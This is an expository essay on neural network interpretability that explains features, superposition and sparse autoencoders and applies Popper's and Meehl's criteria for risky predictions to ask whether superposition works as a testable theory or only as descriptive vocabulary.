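# Predictive theory and descriptive vocabulary in neural network interpretability

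## What features, superposition and linear representation mean

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists layer by layer, and then predicts the next word or word fragment. Training, not a programmer, determines how the model computes these numbers, so researchers have to work out afterwards what they represent. Much of the field now explains them with two linked claims. The first, the linear representation hypothesis, is that networks store properties of the input as directions in a space. The second, superposition, is that networks store more of these properties than the space has dimensions.

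Statements about features and superposition can serve as a theory or as a vocabulary. A theory predicts the result of an experiment in advance, so a different result would count against it. A vocabulary gives researchers words to describe whatever they find. Which role the statements play depends a good deal on how researchers define the terms.

### Activations, features and directions

A layer of the network produces a list of m numbers for each piece of text it processes. This list is the layer's activation, and we can treat it as an arrow in m-dimensional space. In layers where each number passes through its own nonlinear function, researchers call the numbers neurons.

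*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a pattern of activity that tracks text in Arabic script in a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. Such text makes up 0.13% of the model's training tokens (the word fragments it reads) but 81% of the tokens on which the pattern is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. When the researchers set the pattern's strength to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. The pattern draws on 27 neurons with sizeable weights and many others with small ones. The neuron that correlates best with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone inspecting the model one neuron at a time would have missed the pattern.

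"Is in Arabic script" is a feature, in the broad sense of a property of the input that researchers take a network to represent. The pattern across the 512 neurons is its feature direction. With d features, let f₁ to f_d be their values on a given input and w₁ to w_d their directions. The activation is then a weighted sum:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d, or in short h = Wf,

where W is the table whose columns are the directions. For a French sentence about a dog, h would be roughly the "French" direction plus the "dog" direction, plus whatever else the sentence contains.

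The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that real activations have this form. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) define it relative to a list of properties, which somebody has to supply. A layer satisfies the hypothesis for that list if there are directions whose weighted sum approximates the activation across the data. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) had already noted in *Toy Models of Superposition* that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be. The word "linear" also has several competing meanings.

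Researchers do not agree on the definition of a feature either. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, called features the fundamental unit of neural networks and identified them with directions. Elhage and colleagues weighed three definitions. The first, any function of the input, seems wrong because it makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second, properties that people understand, excludes anything a protein-folding model has learned that its users do not understand. They settled provisionally on the third, properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that it is slightly circular. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, defined a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects how the model processes it.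 On that definition a feature is part of the network and need not be a single direction. Prieto and colleagues instead treat a feature as a property of the data, so asking how many features a model has means something different under each definition.

### Why directions overlap, and when it matters

A plane has room for two directions at right angles, a room for three, and a space of m dimensions for m. If a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, some of the directions must overlap. The simplest way to read feature i from an activation is to take the dot product of h with w_i, which gives

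w_i·h = (w_i·w_i) f_i + the sum over all other features j of (w_i·w_j) f_j.

The first term is the signal, and the rest is interference, the error that other active features cause when their directions overlap with w_i. Rearranging the directions cannot remove all of it. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of this literature, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) state that for d unit vectors in m dimensions, the squared overlaps, summed over all ordered pairs of distinct vectors, total at least d(d − m)/m. For five directions in a plane, the minimum is 7.5, which a regular pentagon achieves.

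The number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with m, so a high-dimensional space can hold many features with little interference. Sparsity reduces interference even more, because most features are absent from most inputs. To take an example from Elhage and colleagues, very few words in a body of text refer to Martin Luther King. If each feature is active with probability 1/100, independently of the others, two given features are both active on one input in 10,000. When only one feature is active, a nonlinear step can often remove the interference it causes in the readings of absent ones. This step is usually the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

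Superposition can fit three features into two dimensions, but some inputs then become indistinguishable. Suppose the features' directions are unit vectors 120° apart, so that each pair has a dot product of −1/2. If only one feature is active, with a positive value t, the activation's dot products with the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. ReLU turns these into t, 0 and 0, which are the correct feature values. If all three features are equally active, their directions cancel and the activation is zero, the same as for an empty input, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart. The arrangement is therefore useful only if all three features are rarely active together.

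Interference can help when features are correlated. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress records of which words occur together in passages of Wikipedia, and found that words such as "December" and "Christmas" received overlapping directions. Because of this overlap, the presence of one word raises the network's estimate of the other, which is usually correct because the two tend to appear together. The idea that features should interfere as little as possible applies when they are sparse and uncorrelated.

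### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work out in full the smallest case, where a network stores two features, f₁ and f₂, in a single number. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. The network stores h = f₁ − f₂, so the two directions are +1 and −1. A ReLU decoder reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h).

| f₁, f₂ | Probability | h | ReLU decoder's reading |
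|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | p² | 0 | 0, 0 (wrong) |

The usual score for such a reading is R², which is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the feature's variance. It equals 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a decoder that always outputs the feature's average. Here the mean squared error for each feature is p² and the variance is p(1 − p), so R² = 1 − p/(1 − p). R² is 0.89 at p = 0.1 and 0.99 at p = 0.01, and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

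A linear decoder can only rescale h and add a constant. Half of the variance of h comes from f₁ and half from f₂, and no rescaling separates them, so the best linear R² is exactly 1/2 at every value of p, however sparse the features are. The network could instead use its one number for f₁ alone and always report f₂ as absent, for a total squared error of p. Sharing the dimension between the two features gives an error of 2p², which is smaller whenever p is below 1/2.

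Suppose a researcher fits a linear probe, a linear decoder trained on labelled examples, to this network. The probe scores 0.5, so the researcher may well conclude that the network represents the feature poorly. A colleague with a ReLU decoder finds both features nearly intact, and both measurements are correct.

Prieto and colleagues include this dependence in their definition. A set of features is in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps with at least one other's, and a single decoder recovers every feature in the set with an R² of at least 1 − ε, for a chosen tolerance ε. They call the superposition linear if a linear decoder is enough, and non-linear if only a nonlinear decoder works. The definition does not require more features than dimensions, since two overlapping directions in a ten-dimensional space could satisfy it. Shi and colleagues therefore add a count of recoverable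 features per dimension, and most people use "superposition" to mean a count above one. In the example, the count is two with the ReLU decoder, but zero with a linear decoder for any tolerance below one half.

### The 2022 toy model

In 2020, Olah and colleagues used "superposition" to mean the spreading of a feature across many neurons. Most of the current vocabulary comes from later work by Elhage and colleagues, who built a toy network small enough to show superposition directly.

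1. The experimenters generate artificial inputs, each a list f of d feature values. A value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1.
2. The network compresses the list into m numbers, fewer than d, by computing h = Wf.
3. It rebuilds the list as f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The same table W serves in both steps, so the direction that stores a feature also reads it. The constants b can be negative, which lets the network discard small amounts of interference.
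4. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss, the sum over all features of I_i(f_i − f̂_i)², where I_i is the importance that the experimenters have assigned to feature i.

One of their versions has 20 features and 5 dimensions, and each feature is 0.7 times as important as the one before. As a baseline, they trained the same network without the ReLU. This baseline represents only the five most important features, whatever the sparsity. With the ReLU and sufficiently sparse inputs, the network represents more than five features along overlapping directions, and their arrangement depends on the sparsity and the importances.

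The set-up is useful because the experimenters choose the features and anyone can read their directions off the columns of W. Because the experimenters chose these features, the set-up cannot show that a language model has features of this kind, or that they are as sparse and independent as the artificial ones. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The model is still a standard object of study, and *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses it with all features given equal importance.

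### Polysemantic neurons are a different thing

Superposition first attracted researchers because it would explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several different kinds of input. Olah and colleagues described one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In a language model studied by Bricken and colleagues, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons have to help represent several features.

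Polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition. Suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) in a space of two neurons, so that each neuron carries one feature. If both directions are rotated by 45°, to about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), each neuron responds to both features and looks polysemantic. The dot product of the directions is still zero, so neither feature interferes with the other, and rotating back restores the original arrangement without loss. The definition above refers to directions rather than neurons because overlap between directions does not depend on the choice of axes, while polysemanticity does.

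Bricken and colleagues describe another way a neuron can become polysemantic. Suppose a single neuron can only fire or stay silent, and four equally common features never occur together. Each feature predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, and Bricken and colleagues do not count this as superposition.

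Barez and colleagues treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, which the existence of polysemantic neurons does not prove. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from each possible source.

### Sparse autoencoders and their latents

In a real network researchers can record h, but they know neither W nor f. The most common tool for estimating both is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small second network that researchers train on recorded activations. It computes

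z = ReLU(Uh + b), and then ĥ = Dz + c.

The list z is much longer than h. Each entry of z is a latent with its own direction, a column of D. Training adjusts U, D, b and c to reduce ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …). The first term penalises error in reconstructing the activation. The second penalises latent activity, so that only a few latents are active at a time, and λ sets the balance between the two. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries of z. Engineers call the step from h to z the SAE's encoder, although it reads feature values back from an activation, which is the job of a decoder in the sense used so far.

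Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from their 512-neuron layer, using lists of 512 to 131,072 entries, and called the entries features. Shi and colleagues prefer "latents", because a study has to establish whether an entry matches a feature of the network. The researcher chooses the length of the list, so it doesn't show how many features the network has. An SAE will also return a reconstruction when the activations do not have the assumed form, and Barez and colleagues point out that such methods can find interpretable directions where there is no superposition.

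Evidence for a latent has to come from something that wasn't used to fit the SAE. The Arabic-script latent has two such pieces of evidence. It affects the model's predictions, although this effect played no part in training the SAE, and a second language model, trained from a different random starting point, yielded a latent whose activity correlates with it at 0.91. Bricken and colleagues took the match between models as a sign that models are really composed of features, but they left open the possibility that features are "just a convenient post-hoc description".

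More than m directions in m dimensions must overlap as a matter of geometry, so no experiment on a network could refute this. The scores of 1 − p/(1 − p) and 1/2 follow by algebra from a code that someone specified. The claim that a certain layer of a language model holds its features in superposition is empirical, but it doesn't specify the list of features, the decoder or the tolerance that a researcher must choose before testing it. This raises the question of which of the field's statements let a researcher predict the result of a measurement.

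## What makes a prediction risky, and how to measure it

A correct prediction supports a theory only if it would probably have failed had the theory been false. Many correct predictions do not meet this condition. For example, the prediction that a language model will contain a neuron that responds to several kinds of input will come true whether superposition, a rotation of the axes or something else is responsible. Philosophers and psychologists have developed several ways to tell risky predictions from safe ones, and their methods apply to neural networks with little change.

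### Einstein's number and Adler's explanations

In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (1962), the philosopher Karl Popper recalled a 1919 conversation with the psychologist Alfred Adler, who traced behaviour to feelings of inferiority. Popper described a child whose case did not seem to fit the theory. Adler easily explained it, although he had never seen the child.

Popper made the same point with two imaginary men. One pushes a child into the water to drown it, and the other dies trying to save the child. According to Adler's theory, both men need to prove their daring, the first by committing a crime and the second by attempting a rescue. According to Freud's, the first suffers from repression and the second has achieved sublimation. Admirers of both theories saw confirmations everywhere. Popper concluded that each confirmation showed only that a case could be interpreted in the theory's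 terms, since the opposite behaviour would have fitted just as well.

Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that starlight passing close to the Sun bends by up to 1.75 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Astronomers could check this by photographing stars near the Sun during an eclipse and comparing their positions with those in a night-time photograph. As the philosopher Deborah Mayo recounts in *Heads I win, tails you lose* (2015), the British expeditions of 1919 set out to distinguish three values: zero, if gravity does not affect light; 0.87, if light has mass and obeys Newton's law; and Einstein's 1.75. They had to measure the amount of bending because light would bend towards the Sun under both Einstein's theory and the Newtonian one.

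Popper counted a confirmation only if people who did not know the theory would have expected a different result. He thought that the more a theory rules out, the better it is. He also wanted researchers to agree beforehand which observations would refute the theory. He accepted that an untestable theory may contain important ideas and later become testable, but he denied that observations supported it before then.

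Popper wrote that a result showing the bending to be "definitely absent" would simply have refuted Einstein, but a failure to detect bending need not show that it is absent. A change of focus in one telescope blurred a set of the 1919 plates. If all the plates had looked like that, Mayo argues, astronomers would have reported no bending and would rightly have blamed their instruments. Detecting the predicted bending could still have counted strongly in Einstein's favour, because that result was unlikely if his theory was false. The same asymmetry applies to the linear probe in the earlier two-feature example, so the probe's low score is only weak evidence that the features are missing.

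### Meehl's paradox

The psychologist Paul Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, noticed that better measurement has opposite effects on point predictions, which give a value, and directional predictions, which give only its sign.

Scaling exponents are a simple example. If a network's loss is proportional to 1/width^a, the exponent a sets how fast the loss falls as the network gets wider. Suppose the true exponent is 0.60. One theory predicts exactly 0.50, and another predicts only that the exponent is positive. Three experiments of increasing precision all happen to give an estimate of 0.60.

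| Standard error of the measurement | 95% range | "The exponent is 0.50" | "The exponent is positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −0.18 to 1.38 | survives | not established |
| 0.10 | 0.40 to 0.80 | survives | succeeds |
| 0.02 | 0.56 to 0.64 | fails | succeeds |

Greater precision exposes the error in the point prediction, but it only helps the directional one.

This worried Meehl because psychologists mostly made directional predictions, and two groups of people nearly always differ at least slightly on any measure. In data on more than 55,000 Minnesota school students, he and David Lykken examined 45 variables, including birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking. They found statistically significant relationships in 91% of the pairs of variables. If some difference almost always exists, a worthless theory will predict its direction correctly half the time. Poor measurements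 often miss the difference, so the theory succeeds less often than that, but its chance of success rises towards one half as measurements improve. Better measurements instead lower the chance of success towards zero if a worthless theory makes a point prediction. Meehl compared a directional success to a correct forecast of rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days in April.

Interpretability experiments can have the same problem. Removing almost any direction from a network's activations will change the output a little, and a researcher with enough text will detect the change. "Removing this latent affects the model" is therefore a weak prediction, which rules out much less than "Removing the Arabic-script latent mainly harms the prediction of Arabic characters."

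A theory can make risky predictions without giving exact values. In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978), Meehl recommended that psychologists who could not predict point values predict ranges, orderings, the peaks of curves or the mathematical form of a relationship. If a theory predicts the order in which five abilities will appear during training, a random guess at the order has one chance in 120 of being right. Several directional predictions can also be risky together. Ten independent guesses about direction will all be right by luck about once in a thousand attempts, provided the researcher announced all ten and did not pick them from a longer list.

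At the other extreme, a point prediction can be too strict. With perfect measurement, any discrepancy refutes it, and most theories are at best approximately true. Serlin and Lapsley, in *Rationality in Psychological Research*, replied to Meehl with a "good-enough principle": a theory can deserve further work even if it is literally false. Researchers should therefore measure how close a prediction came as well as how much it ruled out.

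### Scoring a prediction

Meehl proposed such a measure in *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990) and called it the corroboration index. *Predicted as observed* (2022), an article on comparing theoretical predictions with psychological data, gives its definition as

C = (1 − D/S) × (1 − I/S).

- S is the range of values that researchers would expect whether or not the theory is true. Meehl used the German word *Spielraum*, which means room for movement.
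- I is the width of the interval that the theory allows.
- D is the distance by which the observed value misses that interval. It is zero if the value falls inside.

The first factor is closeness and the second is intolerance. Nalborczyk, in *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*, explains that S can come from the definition of a scale, physical limits or background knowledge. For IQ, one might take scores from 55 to 145 as plausible, so S is 90. A theory that predicts that someone's IQ is between 111 and 114 then has an intolerance of 1 − 3/90, or about 0.97.

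Suppose two theories make predictions about a scaling exponent. Before the experiment, everyone agrees that values from −1 to 1 are plausible, so S is 2. The narrow theory implies a value between 0.45 and 0.55, so its I is 0.1. The directional theory implies only that the exponent is positive, so its I is 1.

| Measured exponent | D, narrow theory | Score, narrow theory | D, directional theory | Score, directional theory |
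|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.50 |
| −0.20 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

At 0.52 both theories are right, but the narrow one scores nearly twice as high. If all values between −1 and 1 were equally likely, a random value would fall in the narrow theory's interval 5% of the time and in the directional theory's 50% of the time. At 0.60 the narrow theory is wrong but still scores higher. Meehl intended this, because a near miss by a precise prediction can be more impressive than an easy success.

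The last row is harder to defend, because the narrow theory has the wrong sign but still scores 0.64, which is more than the directional theory can score even when it is right. Hogarty (2000), in *Risky Predictions and Damn Strange Coincidences*, simulated the index and found a similar imbalance, with a prediction's precision influencing the score far more than its accuracy did. Reporting D, I and S separately is therefore safer than relying on their combined score.

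The score also depends on when people choose S. Most researchers expect larger networks to perform better, so they might reasonably limit the plausible exponents to values between 0 and 1. S is then 1, and the directional theory scores zero even when it is correct, because it allows the whole range. A theorist whose narrow prediction has just missed has an incentive to widen the range. Suppose the measured exponent is 0.90, and the theorist then says that anything from −10 to 10 was plausible. S becomes 20, and the score rises from 0.78 to 0.98 without any change in the theory or the data.

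Choosing I afterwards does even more damage. After seeing 0.90, the theorist could change an assumption about the training data and announce that the theory allows values from 0.85 to 0.95. The miss would then score 0.95, the same as a genuine success. If similar changes could produce an interval around any measured value, the theory would score 0.95 whatever the result, so the score would carry no information. I should therefore be the full range of values that the theory can predict when its adjustable assumptions change. If those assumptions can move the prediction anywhere between 0 and 1, and S is also 1, the score is zero.

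### Why a good fit is not enough

Many theories contain free parameters, numbers that a researcher adjusts until the theory matches the data. Roberts and Pashler argue in *How persuasive is a good fit* that a close match should not persuade us unless we also know which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data exclude those results, and what else might plausibly have happened.

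Suppose a researcher measures the loss of networks of five different sizes. A polynomial with five adjustable coefficients can fit any five such measurements exactly, so its perfect fit provides no evidence for it. A power law with two adjustable numbers is less flexible because it cannot fit a loss that falls and then rises. This restriction matters only if the measurements are precise enough to rule out such a rise. Even then, if every serious theory predicts that loss falls smoothly with size, the power law has ruled out a rise that nobody expected.

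Roberts and Pashler found no case in the history of psychology in which a theory supported mainly by good fits to data had led to demonstrable progress. They propose working out how a theory limits the possible results, checking how well the data agree with those limits, and asking whether plausible alternative results would have fallen outside them.

Some measures reduce a model's flexibility to a single number, such as the share of all possible data patterns that the model can produce. In *Model Flexibility Analysis does not measure the persuasiveness of a fit*, Evans, Howard and colleagues (2017) reject one such measure as unreliable. One difficulty, which also affects Meehl's S, is that somebody has to decide which patterns count as possible.

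### Auxiliary assumptions and novel facts

Theories rarely imply a measurement on their own. Meehl (2003), in *Causal and inferential relations between substantive theory, statistical hypothesis, and observational data*, wrote the structure of a test as

T · (A · C_p · A_I · C_n) → (O₁ ⊃ O₂).

T is the theory, A stands for the other theories the experiment relies on, C_p is the assumption that nothing else interferes, A_I covers the instruments, and C_n covers the experimental conditions. If all five hold, then whenever researchers observe O₁ they should also observe O₂. If they observe O₁ but not O₂, it follows only that at least one of the five is false.

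Suppose a researcher expects an SAE to find a latent for sarcasm because they think the model stores its features in superposition. The researcher is also assuming that sarcasm is one of the model's features, that it is rare enough, that the SAE's training worked, and that human labellers recognised sarcasm correctly. If no latent turns up, the researcher can blame any of these assumptions and keep the theory of superposition.

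Meehl described how a researcher can spend years blaming failures on auxiliary assumptions. The researcher makes the blamed assumption the subject of the next experiment, which introduces new assumptions that can be blamed in turn. The result looks like a coherent research programme, but none of the experiments has tested the theory.

Sometimes the auxiliary assumption really is at fault, as when a photographic plate is blurred. The philosopher Imre Lakatos accepted that scientists protect the core of a theory by adjusting the assumptions around it. As Meehl describes his view, a research programme is progressive if its adjustments lead to new predictions, those predictions pass new tests, and the adjustments draw on the theory's own ideas. It is degenerating if the adjustments only explain away failures. Meehl added that a theory deserves this protection only if it has already predicted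 results that would otherwise have been very strange coincidences.

Suppose supporters of the narrow theory that missed, with a measured exponent of 0.90, blame the training data, in which some features are far more common than others. So far they have only accommodated a failure. But if their explanation is right, training on data with equally common features should bring the exponent back to between 0.45 and 0.55. Nobody has run that experiment, and the prediction could fail. If the exponent does fall in that range, they will have predicted a novel fact.

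### Explanations that are hard to vary

The physicist David Deutsch looks for a similar quality in the explanation itself. A good explanation, for Deutsch, is hard to vary: one cannot easily modify it to accommodate a result that contradicts it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, turned this idea into a formula for mechanistic interpretability. For an explanation E,

hv(E) = log P(data | E) − k(E),

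where P(data | E) is the probability of the observed data if E is true, and k(E) is the complexity of E, for example the length of the shortest program that generates it. E is hard to vary if hv is at a local maximum, so that no small edit to E increases it.

Suppose an explanation takes 20 bits to write down, and the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gives the data is −40. Its hv is −40 − 20 = −60. Someone then adds an exception to cover a result that the explanation fits poorly. The logarithm improves to −35, but the explanation now takes 28 bits, so hv falls to −63 and the exception is not worth adding. If the exception had needed only two extra bits, hv would have risen to −57, and the original explanation would not have been hard to vary.

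Ayonrinde and Jaburi suspect that explanations based on SAEs may be too easy to vary. Some latents help reconstruct an activation but have little effect on what the model does with it, so their values are effectively free parameters. Researchers also add latents, or let more of them be active at once, without clear justification.

The formula has limits as a test of prediction. Its result can depend on the measure of complexity, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that interpretability researchers have not settled on one. The formula also calculates probability only for the data used to build the explanation, although their verbal description requires that changing the explanation make it less successful on new data. A best-fit curve can satisfy the formula, because any small change to its parameters makes the fit worse. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore assess success on new data separately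 and call this fruitfulness. They also distinguish new data that resemble the old from data that researchers seek out because the explanation might fail there.

### Derivation, extrapolation and explanation afterwards

Researchers use the word "prediction" for three different achievements.

A derived prediction follows from a proposed mechanism. For example, if a network uses the earlier code f₁ − f₂ and each feature is active a fifth of the time, a ReLU decoder should reach an R² of 0.75. This value is calculated algebraically, without measuring a trained network, so checking it against one tests the claim that training will produce this code. An R² of 0.6 in a trained network would refute that claim, unless the measurement was wrong.

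An extrapolation continues a pattern from earlier measurements. Suppose networks of width 128, 256 and 512 have losses of 0.400, 0.283 and 0.200. Each doubling of width multiplies the loss by about 0.71, which fits a power law with an exponent of 0.5 and gives a loss of about 0.141 at a width of 1,024. This is a real prediction, since the curve might flatten out. But the exponent came from the earlier runs, and the researcher would have used 0.3 if those runs had given 0.3. A success supports the assumption that the trend continues, and it equally supports every mechanism that produces a power law. *Predicted as observed* draws a similar distinction between a generalisation from past observations and a theory that implies its prediction before anyone observes the result.

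In the third case, a researcher explains a result they already know. Suppose they see a network arrange five features as a regular pentagon in a plane, then show that a regular pentagon minimises the total squared overlap between the features' directions. The mathematics is right and may well identify the cause. But the researcher knew the answer when choosing which quantity to minimise, and a different quantity might have seemed natural if the network had produced a different shape. If the researcher uses the same calculation to work out an arrangement in three dimensions before training the network, the result is a derived prediction.

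### Four questions for any claimed prediction

1. Did someone derive the prediction from the theory? It helps to list every number that went into it and find out where each came from. If the crucial number came from the same kind of measurement that the theory is meant to explain, a success is evidence for a pattern and only weak evidence for the mechanism.

2. Did someone fix it in advance? A dated prediction is not enough if the researcher can still choose how to test it. A prediction about superposition, for example, needs a list of features, a decoder and a tolerance before the experiment begins. An older result can still test a theory if the derivation leaves nothing to adjust, but outsiders will find it harder to check that nobody used the result to build the theory.

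3. What does it exclude? The answer should name results that could plausibly have occurred and that the experiment was precise enough to detect.

4. Do rival theories expect something else? The rivals should include unexciting ones, such as the possibility that an untrained network would give the same result. They should also include other detailed mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a case in which two teams studied the same algorithmic task and produced explanations of the same model that both appeared valid, although the mechanisms were incompatible. Only an experiment on which the two explanations disagree can help to decide between them.

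## How superposition can be made to fit any result

Superposition leads to risky predictions about the 2022 toy network because the people who built it chose its features and know how common and how important each one is. Nobody knows these things about a language model's features, so a researcher can fill them in after an experiment and describe almost any outcome as superposition.

### What the toy model predicts

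The toy network can drop a feature, give it a dimension of its own, or store it along a direction that overlaps with others. Elhage and colleagues mapped which of these happens when the network has two features but only one dimension. They held the first feature's importance at 1 and varied the second's from 0.1 to 10. They also varied how often the features were active, from every input down to 1% of inputs. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The resulting chart has sharp borders between its regions. They call it a phase diagram, after the charts that show when a substance is solid, liquid or gas.

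We can calculate where the border should fall between dropping the second feature and giving the two features opposite directions. Suppose each feature is active with probability p, and an active feature's value is uniformly random between 0 and 1. Let r be the second feature's importance relative to the first. For simplicity, we ignore the constants b. The square of an active feature's value averages 1/3, so dropping the second feature gives an expected loss of rp/3. With opposite directions, errors occur only when both features are active, which has probability p². Both readings are then wrong by the smaller of the two values, whose square averages 1/6, so the expected loss is (1 + r)p²/6. Opposite directions therefore give a lower loss than dropping the second feature when p is below 2r/(1 + r).

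If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, the border lies at p = 0.18. The losses below are in thousandths.

| Probability of being active | Cost of dropping the second feature | Cost of sharing | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.7 | 45.8 | drop |
| 0.2 | 6.7 | 7.3 | drop |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 1.8 | share |
| 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.02 | share |

The second feature's weight jumps from 0 just above the border to −1 just below it. A well-trained network that shared the dimension at p = 0.5, or dropped the second feature at p = 0.01, would contradict the calculation. Elhage and colleagues compared their own calculations with trained networks and found a sudden change in both.

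Even here, the prediction depends on which arrangements the theorist thinks to compare. Shi and colleagues recount that Tom McGrath calculated the exact loss for the version without constants and found another region, in which both features point the same way and the network outputs roughly their average. If the features are equally important and always active, the loss for this arrangement is 1/12, compared with 1/3 when the network drops either feature or gives them opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues also calculated the case of three features in two dimensions but left out the arrangement in which all three share the plane.

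### Six unknowns in a real network

To make the same kind of prediction for a language model, a researcher would need to know what its features are, how many there are, how often each is active and how much each matters. The researcher would also have to choose a decoder and a tolerance for error.

Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that real models offer no ground truth about their features, so a researcher can use superposition to excuse any failed search, as in the earlier sarcasm example. To prevent this, the researcher must list properties and label examples of them before looking inside the network. Board games make such a list practical. Karvonen and colleagues (2024), whose work Shi and colleagues review, studied networks that predict moves in chess and Othello, where the rules define the state of every square. The list is still partial, because the network may also represent properties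 of a position that the rules do not mention.

Superposition, in the usual sense, requires a layer to represent more features than it has dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) found neurons in the early layers of language models that respond to a particular compound word and also to unrelated phrases. Summing the activations of three such neurons separated one compound almost perfectly from other word combinations. They interpreted this as superposition, but did not try to show that the layer held more features than neurons. Showing that would require a single decoder that recovers more properties than the layer has dimensions. The properties counted would also have to exclude mixtures such as "cat plus car", because a linear decoder that recovers two features also recovers every mixture of them, and the count would have no limit.

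It can be hard to establish how often a feature is active. For a named property, people can label a sample of text and count. The activity of SAE latents can't replace that count, because the researcher's choice of λ or k largely determines how rarely they fire. Elhage and colleagues note that the image classifier InceptionV1 has a larger share of polysemantic neurons in its later layers. They suggest this may be because later layers detect rarer things, such as floppy ears instead of edges. If the share had fallen, someone could have explained that too, by saying that later features matter more to the classification and so get neurons of their own. Counting how often the features occur would test the published explanation.

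The critical frequency also depends on the model. Scherlis and colleagues (2022) analysed a toy model with a different loss, in which sharing can reduce the loss only if a feature's kurtosis exceeds 3, the value for a normal distribution. Kurtosis measures how much of a quantity's variation comes from rare, extreme values. An on-off feature that is usually off meets this condition if it is active on fewer than about 21% of inputs.

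In a real network, a feature's importance is how much it improves predictions, and researchers usually estimate it by removing the feature. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing a neuron for French text raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but removing one from a model with 6.9 billion parameters raised it by only 0.2%. French may matter less to the larger model, or other neurons may carry the same information. Removal also can't measure the importance of features the network has dropped. Researchers could get a better estimate by giving a copy of the model the feature's true value and measuring how far its loss falls.

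The choice of decoder can change the answer completely, as the earlier two-feature code showed, and it also affects how many dimensions a layer needs. Shi and colleagues compare decoders that must recover every combination of up to k active features. A single linear map needs a width that grows almost as fast as k², while a decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of each activation needs a width roughly proportional to k. Raising k from 20 to 100 therefore multiplies the required width by about 25 for the linear map and about five for the searching decoder. A decoder may also read features that the network never learned to compute. Hänni and colleagues (2024) proved that suitable random one-layer networks already make the logical AND of every pair of inputs readable by a linear map. One principled choice of decoder is a linear map followed by a ReLU, which resembles what the next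 layer can do, but whether networks use only features readable in this way is an open question.

Changing the tolerance can turn a failure into a success without any change in the network. The code f₁ − f₂, which earlier gave an R² of 0.75 with features active a fifth of the time, counts as superposition if the tolerance is 0.3 but not if it is 0.2. A researcher could justify a tolerance by adding errors of known size to a feature and measuring how large they can get before the model's predictions get worse.

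With these choices open, a researcher can run the border calculation backwards. They can conclude that a feature the network dropped must have been too common or too unimportant, and that a feature it stored with overlap must have been rare or important enough. These inferences may be true, but no result could have contradicted them, so a theory used this way scores zero on Meehl's index.

### Four opposite findings

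Researchers have used superposition to explain both polysemantic neurons and clean neurons, which have a single meaning. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with ten features and five ReLU neurons. When features were active at least half the time, each neuron served one feature. When they were active between 20% and 50% of the time, three features kept their own neurons and three more shared the other two. Below about 8%, every neuron was polysemantic. They then listed polysemantic neurons, and the mixture of polysemantic and clean neurons within a layer, among the observations of real networks that agree with their toy models. Since the toy networks range from entirely clean to entirely polysemantic, any mixture would have agreed with them. Measuring how often features are active in the real networks would have ruled out most mixtures.

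An SAE that reconstructs activations well also seems to support superposition. *Case Study*, an online assessment of the superposition hypothesis, describes this reading and warns that work on SAEs sometimes treats superposition in real models as established. It calls superposition "a validated theory looking for a confirmed instance in a real model". Good reconstruction could also come from redundant encoding or from an SAE with more latents than it needs. A stricter test would strengthen one feature in a real model and check whether its effect on other features grows with the overlap between their directions, as it does in toy models.

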